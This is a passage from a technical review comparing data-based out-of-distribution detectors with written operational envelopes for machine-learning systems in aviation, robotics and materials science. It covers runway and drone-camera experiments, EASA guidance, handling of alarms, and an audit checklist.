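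The score also detected the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard test case unlike the flows in the training data. After 5 and 10 steps, the vortex had a higher round-trip error than any of the 50 familiar runs. The spread of five random simulations had predicted error slightly better on familiar runs, but after 5 steps it was smallest for the vortex, which made the vortex look like the safest run. Because only one unfamiliar flow was tested, the result shows that the spread can fail badly but not how often the round-trip score would succeed.

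Performance also varied between systems. On a turbulent layer of gas, the correlation between the score and the true error after a fixed number of steps was only 0.11, because runs there differed little in difficulty. Forward and backward errors can cancel. Suppose an object moves 1 metre per step, but the model moves it 1.1 metres per step in both directions. After ten steps forward, the prediction is wrong by 1 metre, but ten steps back return the object to its starting point.

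In robotics, a simulator also takes a control input, such as a steering command. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a detector can miss large errors when the simulator responds too weakly to that input. The team trained a simulator on images of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, using only runs without a collision. Near the obstacle, these runs included many positions but few different steering commands, because most others would have caused a crash. The simulator therefore predicted nearly the same next state whatever the command. Even for a dangerous command, the prediction resembled the safe training runs, so the detector, which scored the predicted state, raised no alarm.

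They also proved when this must happen. Let d be the difference between a new command and one in the training data. Suppose that the true next state changes by at least m·d, while the predicted state changes by at most L·d, where L is smaller than m. If the prediction for the training command has error e₀, the error for the new command is at least

(m − L)d − e₀

The detector's score rises by at most K·L·d, where K is the most the score can change per unit of change in the prediction. If the training command's score is g below the threshold, the detector accepts every command with K·L·d ≤ g. With m = 1, L = 0.2, K = 1, e₀ = 0.1 and g = 0.5, any command between 1.375 and 2.5 units away has an error above 1 and still passes, if the assumptions hold over that distance.

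The experiments showed the same effect. As commands moved away from the training data, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below a threshold set to accept 90% of familiar inputs. Disagreement within an ensemble sometimes fell because its members had the same weak response. A density score reacted more strongly but still missed some dangerous commands. A conformal threshold can't prevent such misses, since it controls only how often familiar inputs raise alarms.

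Yu, Li and colleagues added a training penalty that, where data are plentiful, makes predictions respond more to the controls. This improved detection and made planning safer in their simulated and real-robot tests, though it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for unfamiliar commands.

Their result helps judge the encoder bottleneck in the crystal benchmark. If a network's features don't reflect a crystal's chemical family, the missing alarm does no harm as long as the property hardly depends on that family. In the steering example, the correct answer depends on something the simulator is insensitive to, so the same insensitivity causes both the error and the missing alarm.

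### Why earlier studies found closer tracking

The older studies with small models and chosen descriptors seem to support data-based boundaries much more strongly than the crystal benchmark does. Part of the difference comes from what each study measured. The AUROC of 0.531 measures how well a score identifies the source of a crystal, while Janet's team and Meyer and Pebesma compared their scores directly with errors. The abstention results, which are a fairer comparison, show a modest relationship. The R² of 0.82 for maps was for averages over a window, and it fell to 0.21 for individual locations.

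The choice of test data also affects how well detectors score. Janet and colleagues picked molecules far from their training set, and the error on them was nearly six times the training error. The crystal benchmark chose its test groups by fixed rules, and the groups outside the training data were often no harder to predict. Its results suggest that detectors improve as the gap in error between unfamiliar and familiar data grows, so a test with only shifts that raise the error would probably have given higher AUROCs. The simulated maps also favoured the detectors, because missing data caused most of the maps' errors.

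It is less clear that chosen descriptors are better than learned features. Descriptors can keep information that a trained network discards, and on the maps, weighting them by importance made distance match error more closely. But Janet and colleagues found that distance in their network's last hidden layer worked better than distance between the descriptors, many of which mattered little to the prediction. Their network was small and started from descriptors designed by chemists, whereas the graph networks had to learn everything from the arrangement of atoms.

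Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng suggest applying their detectors to descriptors of the crystals as a next step. Running the same detectors on descriptors and on learned features, then comparing each set of results with the error on each crystal, would show how much of the weak result comes from the networks' features and how much from the choice of foreign groups.

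## Using a detector beside or in place of a written envelope

A detector that catches errors well can still be unsuitable as the only boundary, because people who did not build the model also have to agree on its limits, plan around them and check them. For example, an airline that wants to use a camera-based landing system at a new airport needs to know beforehand whether it may use the system there.

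With a written envelope, the airline can answer that question on the ground. If the envelope requires clear daylight and a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, the airline can compare those limits with the forecast and the airport's published approach. In flight, the sensors that check the descent path still work if the camera fails. A pilot or a regulator can also dispute the 3.8-degree limit without seeing any training data.

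A detector produces a result only when it receives an input. It may flag a smeared lens or an odd runway surface that nobody thought to list. But its boundary consists of numbers in feature space that change whenever engineers retrain the encoder. A hazy approach that passed before retraining could set off an alarm afterward, even though the manual is the same. To examine the boundary, a regulator needs the network, the stored features and probably the training images, which the supplier may not be willing or allowed to share.

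The wider the envelope, the more a system depends on its monitors. Hodge and colleagues point out that for a car meant to drive anywhere, the envelope covers the whole real world. It then excludes nothing, so the system relies entirely on the monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested a written envelope and two data-based checks on the same runway detector. They first discarded the 36% of training images outside the landing cone. They then trained the model, a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. They kept all the images of a runway in the same group because those images are nearly alike, so a random split would have made the validation too easy.

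The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 further runways. The model had to draw a box around the runway. It was counted wrong if it missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

The *envelope check* compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the landing cone. It did not cover the weather because the images came with no weather data. The *image-statistics check* measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (here, the variety of grey levels). It raised an alarm if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The *feature-box check* was a box monitor, built only from correct detections, on the network's last layer before the output.

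The first two columns of figures below are shares of all test images. The last two are calculated from the published results.

| Check | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
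| Feature boxes | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Envelope and feature boxes | 7.4% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

If images were rejected at random, 20.2% of the rejected images would be errors. The envelope check rejected about 453 images and caught about 102 errors, while random rejection of as many images would have caught about 92. That difference could be due to chance, and the image-statistics check did no better. The feature-box check had a real advantage. It caught about 88 errors, compared with 47 for random rejection of the same number of images, but 62% of the images it rejected had correct answers.

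The envelope check did poorly because the model was almost as accurate on images from outside the cone (about 78%) as on images from inside it (80%), although Dario and colleagues had trained it only on images from inside. On this evidence, knowing whether an image was taken inside the cone does little to predict whether this model will get it wrong. There may be other good reasons to keep an aircraft inside the cone.

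Each of the three checks caught between 20% and 23% of the errors, and together they caught 48%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement each other, since this is almost as many errors as their separate gains would suggest. Three unrelated checks with the same individual rates would together catch about 51%. The results therefore support a weaker claim, that the checks mostly caught different errors, which would also be true of checks that rejected images at random.

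The image-statistics check also shows that a threshold set on training data can reject more new images than expected. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of a cut-off. A 1% cut-off at each end of four distributions should reject at most 8% of images like the training ones, but the check rejected 19% of the test images. Either the new runways look different from the 22 used in training or the fitted curves are poor. Calibration on held-out runways would have revealed the higher rate before the test.

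With all three checks running, the system rejected 41% of the images and was still wrong on 17.7% of the rest. Dario and colleagues consider its availability too low for a safety-critical system.

### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the envelope check could not detect the changes. The table shows the results at medium strength. A check that rejected images at random would, on average, catch the same percentage of errors as it rejected of images, so a check does better than chance only if its percentage of errors caught is higher than its percentage of images rejected.

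| Corruption | Error rate | Image statistics: errors caught | Images rejected | Feature boxes: errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% | 22% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 21% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 14% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 18% |

The ranking reverses when the checks are compared by errors removed. The image-statistics check removes far more errors than the feature-box check in four of the five rows, but it does so by rejecting nearly every image. In all 15 settings, the share of errors it caught was at most four percentage points above the share of images it rejected, so it detected the corruption but did not separate the corrupted images the model would get wrong from those it would get right.

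Whether it makes sense to reject nearly all images in a given condition depends on how often the model is wrong there. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the images, and switching it off was clearly right. In the strongest fog, it was correct on 71%, but the check discarded 94% of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because such conditions are rare.

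The image-statistics check is easier to defend for fog, because the written envelope already requires clear daylight without fog and the system had no sensor to check the weather. The check rejected 40% of images in light fog and 95% in the strongest fog, compared with 19% of unaltered images. It partly enforced a written condition that nothing else in the system could verify, which may be the most useful role for a simple detector beside an envelope.

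The feature-box check did worse than random rejection at every noise strength. One possible reason is that it examines features only where the network detects a runway, so it may have nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway. Dario and colleagues observe more generally that whatever disturbs a network can also affect a monitor that reads its features, and they recommend running a check on the raw image first.

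They also class any method that reads a network's features or outputs as a monitor of the model, not of the input. An unusual feature vector can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the alarm doesn't show which was the cause. By this definition, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance on the deployed network's features are model monitors too. These monitors should be judged by how well they detect the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues argued, and they are a poor substitute for a statement about operating conditions.

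### Flight tests in which the envelope helped

Written envelopes may still help against errors, despite the runway result. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested one at the German Aerospace Center. They flew a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for an air taxi, with a network that looked for people on the landing site, and used mannequins as the people.

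Their envelope allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. It also confined the drone to a mapped area of the airfield, which kept unfamiliar backgrounds such as trees and streets out of view. They based the limits on the available training data and their own judgement, so the written envelope partly described the data.

Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 of the 6,993 images. Across all the flights, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were right. On images inside the envelope, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were right. The published scores do not show how many correct detections the filter threw away.

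The results probably differ from the runway test because the parameters affect the image differently and the aircraft strayed outside the limits by different amounts. Doubling the height halves the apparent size of a person, which leaves a network trained on larger figures with less detail to use. An envelope check catches errors when going outside its limits makes the task harder. Engineers can test whether this is true of each limit, and widen or drop the ones that make no difference.

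On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Height, speed and angle were within limits, so the envelope could not reveal the blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on normal flights. The amount of edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between the two would have separated the taped flight from the normal ones perfectly. A written list of conditions tends to leave out this kind of fault, but the test covered only one fault on one flight and doesn't show how many detections the blur spoiled.

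### What aviation and road standards ask for

Under European aviation guidance, a detector fairly clearly supplements the written envelope rather than replacing it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its objectives for machine learning in a concept paper, the second issue of which was published in March 2024. Torens and colleagues quote the relevant objectives. An applicant should define the parameters of the machine-learning component's envelope and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system. The requirements should cover both monitoring of that envelope and detection of foreign inputs. The system should be able to check that its inputs stay within limits "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", and should warn the user about unsafe conditions early enough for the user to act.

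The guidance therefore calls for both a written envelope and a detector. A supplier who offered only a detector would leave several objectives unmet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also requires a defined envelope for the machine-learning component.

Binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual domains of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more automated operations, in which the human user may not be present to take over, so the response to an alarm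 becomes more important.

For a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed questions that a regulator might ask an applicant, including where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment. A feature-space detector helps the applicant answer the last question, but it cannot provide written answers to the other two.

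An industry process standard, known as both ARP 6983 and ED-324, is also in preparation. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025, and in 2025 Torens and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

Road standards also start from a description in words. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists the main ones at the time. The British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503, then a draft, provide vocabularies for describing an envelope. UL 4600 covers the safety of autonomous products, and ISO was developing PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. ISO 34503 sorts conditions into fixed scenery, moving objects, and environmental conditions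 such as weather. Engineers combine these into driving scenarios and test the vehicle in them.

### Envelopes that describe the data

Kaakai and colleagues think that scenarios are not enough for aviation, and propose an envelope that also sorts the data a model may receive. Their example is a machine-learning component used during take-off. The component's envelope covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, and speeds up to Mach 0.4. The model's envelope begins at sea level, because too few take-offs have been recorded below it to train on. For a take-off below sea level, the component must pass the input to another function instead of the model.

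In this arrangement, the buyer receives the wider envelope, in which the component as a whole must work. A data-based boundary can serve as the narrower envelope and determine which part of the component responds. If retraining moves that boundary, the promise to the buyer can stay the same as long as the alternative function covers the difference.

The scheme also identifies inputs that are within every listed limit but should have been excluded. Mach number is airspeed divided by the speed of sound, and the speed of sound rises with air temperature. On a day warmer than those in the training data, the same airspeed therefore gives a lower Mach number. The model receives a pair of values that looks normal, and it may respond as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. The envelope doesn't exclude this input because it has no temperature limit.

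A detector can respond to a condition missing from the written envelope only if the condition changes the inputs it reads. The image-statistics check reacted strongly to noise, which the runway envelope doesn't mention. In the take-off example, however, a detector that receives only altitude and Mach number would be given a familiar pair of values. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect inputs affected by a missing parameter, since anyone able to detect them would have listed the parameter. Their warning holds for the take-off example but is too pessimistic for cameras.

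Data errors can go undetected in the same way. If a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the value falls in the middle of the take-off envelope, and both the written envelope and the detector accept it. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking the value against an independent sensor of a different kind.

### Turning a data boundary into words

Belcaid and colleagues, who were building a camera system to spot intruding drones, show how to translate a written envelope into measurable properties of an image. Their written envelope specifies two types of drone, sizes from half a metre to one metre, urban to rural surroundings, and hours from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. From this they derived limits on image properties, including mean brightness, the size of the drone in pixels, and the coarseness of the background pattern. They also specified a distribution, with drones equally likely to appear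 anywhere in the picture.

In the original data, 70% of the objects were in a small area at the centre of the image. Every one of those images could have passed a check on ranges alone, but a network trained on them might have learned to detect objects only in the middle. The team cropped and recombined images until the object positions were evenly spread, which more than tripled the size of the dataset.

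Describing a detector's boundary in words is harder. One approach is to learn a second, more readable monitor. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes using counterexamples to learn a monitor that predicts, from quantities the system can observe, whether the system is about to leave its envelope. If those quantities are height, sun angle and visibility, a person can read the monitor.

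An auditor can do something similar with a detector's alarms. Suppose that 10,000 recorded frames produce 600 alarms, and that 450 of those occur among the 500 frames with the sun less than 5 degrees above the horizon. The supplier can then tell the buyer that the system will usually be unavailable in low sun. That rule accounts for 75% of the alarms. The other 150 fit no known description and occur on 1.6% of the remaining frames. The manual should include both figures, because nobody can plan for the unexplained alarms. The auditor would need to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

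*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* looks for describable terms inside a network that locates four points on a runway. The method splits the network's internal features into 512 components, each a direction in feature space, and compares how often each component is active in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. It classes components that are active about equally often in all four sources as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and the rest as style, such as a simulator's colours. About 82% of the weight in the network's output was on content components.

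The monitor then checks which components are active in a new image. Using only 34 of them, it achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in separating images with a runway from crops that cut off all four runway corners. An alarm can identify the missing components, which is more useful to an engineer than a distance of 40. But detecting whether a runway is in the picture is easier than predicting the model's errors, which the paper does not test.

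The division into content and style also depends on the sources. If all four show clear skies, a component that relies on clear skies could count as content. A second model, trained from scratch, put about the same weight on content (80%), but its median error on the test images was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the original. A high share of content is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The paper presents the monitor as an addition to envelope checks and distance detectors, not a replacement.

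### After an alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if it leads to a safer action. In the drone tests, the software accepted the network's detections only when both the envelope and the image checks passed. Torens and colleagues describe a warning light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds, so that a pilot can tell a brief glitch from a lasting problem. The pilot can also look for people in the camera picture. The system could disable automatic landing and hand over control. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights tested no automatic response.

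A pilot needs time to take over, so Torens and colleagues suggest placing warning levels inside the envelope to alert the pilot before the system reaches the limit. These levels are simple to set for height or speed, which change gradually and have known units, but harder to set for a feature-space score, which can jump from one frame to the next.

The designer also has to decide when the model may resume. If the system switches back as soon as the score drops below the threshold, inputs near the threshold can make it alternate rapidly between the model and the fallback. A lower threshold for resuming, or a minimum waiting time, would prevent this but keep the model out of use for longer. If the fallback is much less capable than the model, frequent alarms will stop the system from doing its job. Torens and colleagues also note that an attacker could exploit false detections of people to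 block landings, perhaps at several sites at once. False alarms from a detector could have the same effect.

The right response to an unusual input depends on why it is unusual. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. Slowing down and looking again may fix the blur but will not make the network recognize a new sign. A single score for how unusual an input is does not distinguish these cases, which is another reason to run an image check alongside a feature check.

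Some responses to alarms come weeks later. If the alarms reveal a lasting change, engineers may have to retrain the model and the detector. Hodge and colleagues would also have them revise the envelope and the *safety case*, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. If the alarms reveal a part of the envelope with too little training data, the operator can narrow the envelope until more data are available.

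### A short audit

The steps below draw on these experiments. They are for a supplier that already has a written envelope and wants to add a detector, or to use one to relax some of the written limits.

1. For each condition in the written envelope, name the sensor or check that enforces it. Mark every condition that nothing checks, as with fog in the runway experiment.
2. Record the exact versions of the model, encoder, reference data, score and threshold. Repeat the audit if any of them changes.
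3. Measure the false-alarm rate on whole groups that played no part in training, such as new runways or new hospitals, and report its uncertainty.
4. Run the envelope check and the detector on the same labelled inputs, including some outside the envelope and some with realistic faults. Count the errors and the correct answers that each one rejects, alone and together.
5. Compare each check with random rejection of the same number of inputs and with the model's own confidence. Report the error rate on the inputs that the system still answers.
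6. Describe the alarms in terms of recorded conditions, and state what share remains unexplained.
7. Trigger alarms at the worst moments in a simulator, including long runs of false ones. Time the handover, test the fallback and check the rule for resuming.
8. In service, have people review the alarms and a random sample of accepted inputs, and name the person who can narrow the envelope or withdraw the system.

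A supplier who wants to drop a written limit should show in steps 4 and 5 that the model's error rate beyond that limit is acceptable with the detector running. The runway model's similar accuracy inside and outside the cone would be a reason to investigate wider angles, one parameter at a time. This similarity would not justify removing the limit on fog, because the detector helps enforce that limit by recognising fog.
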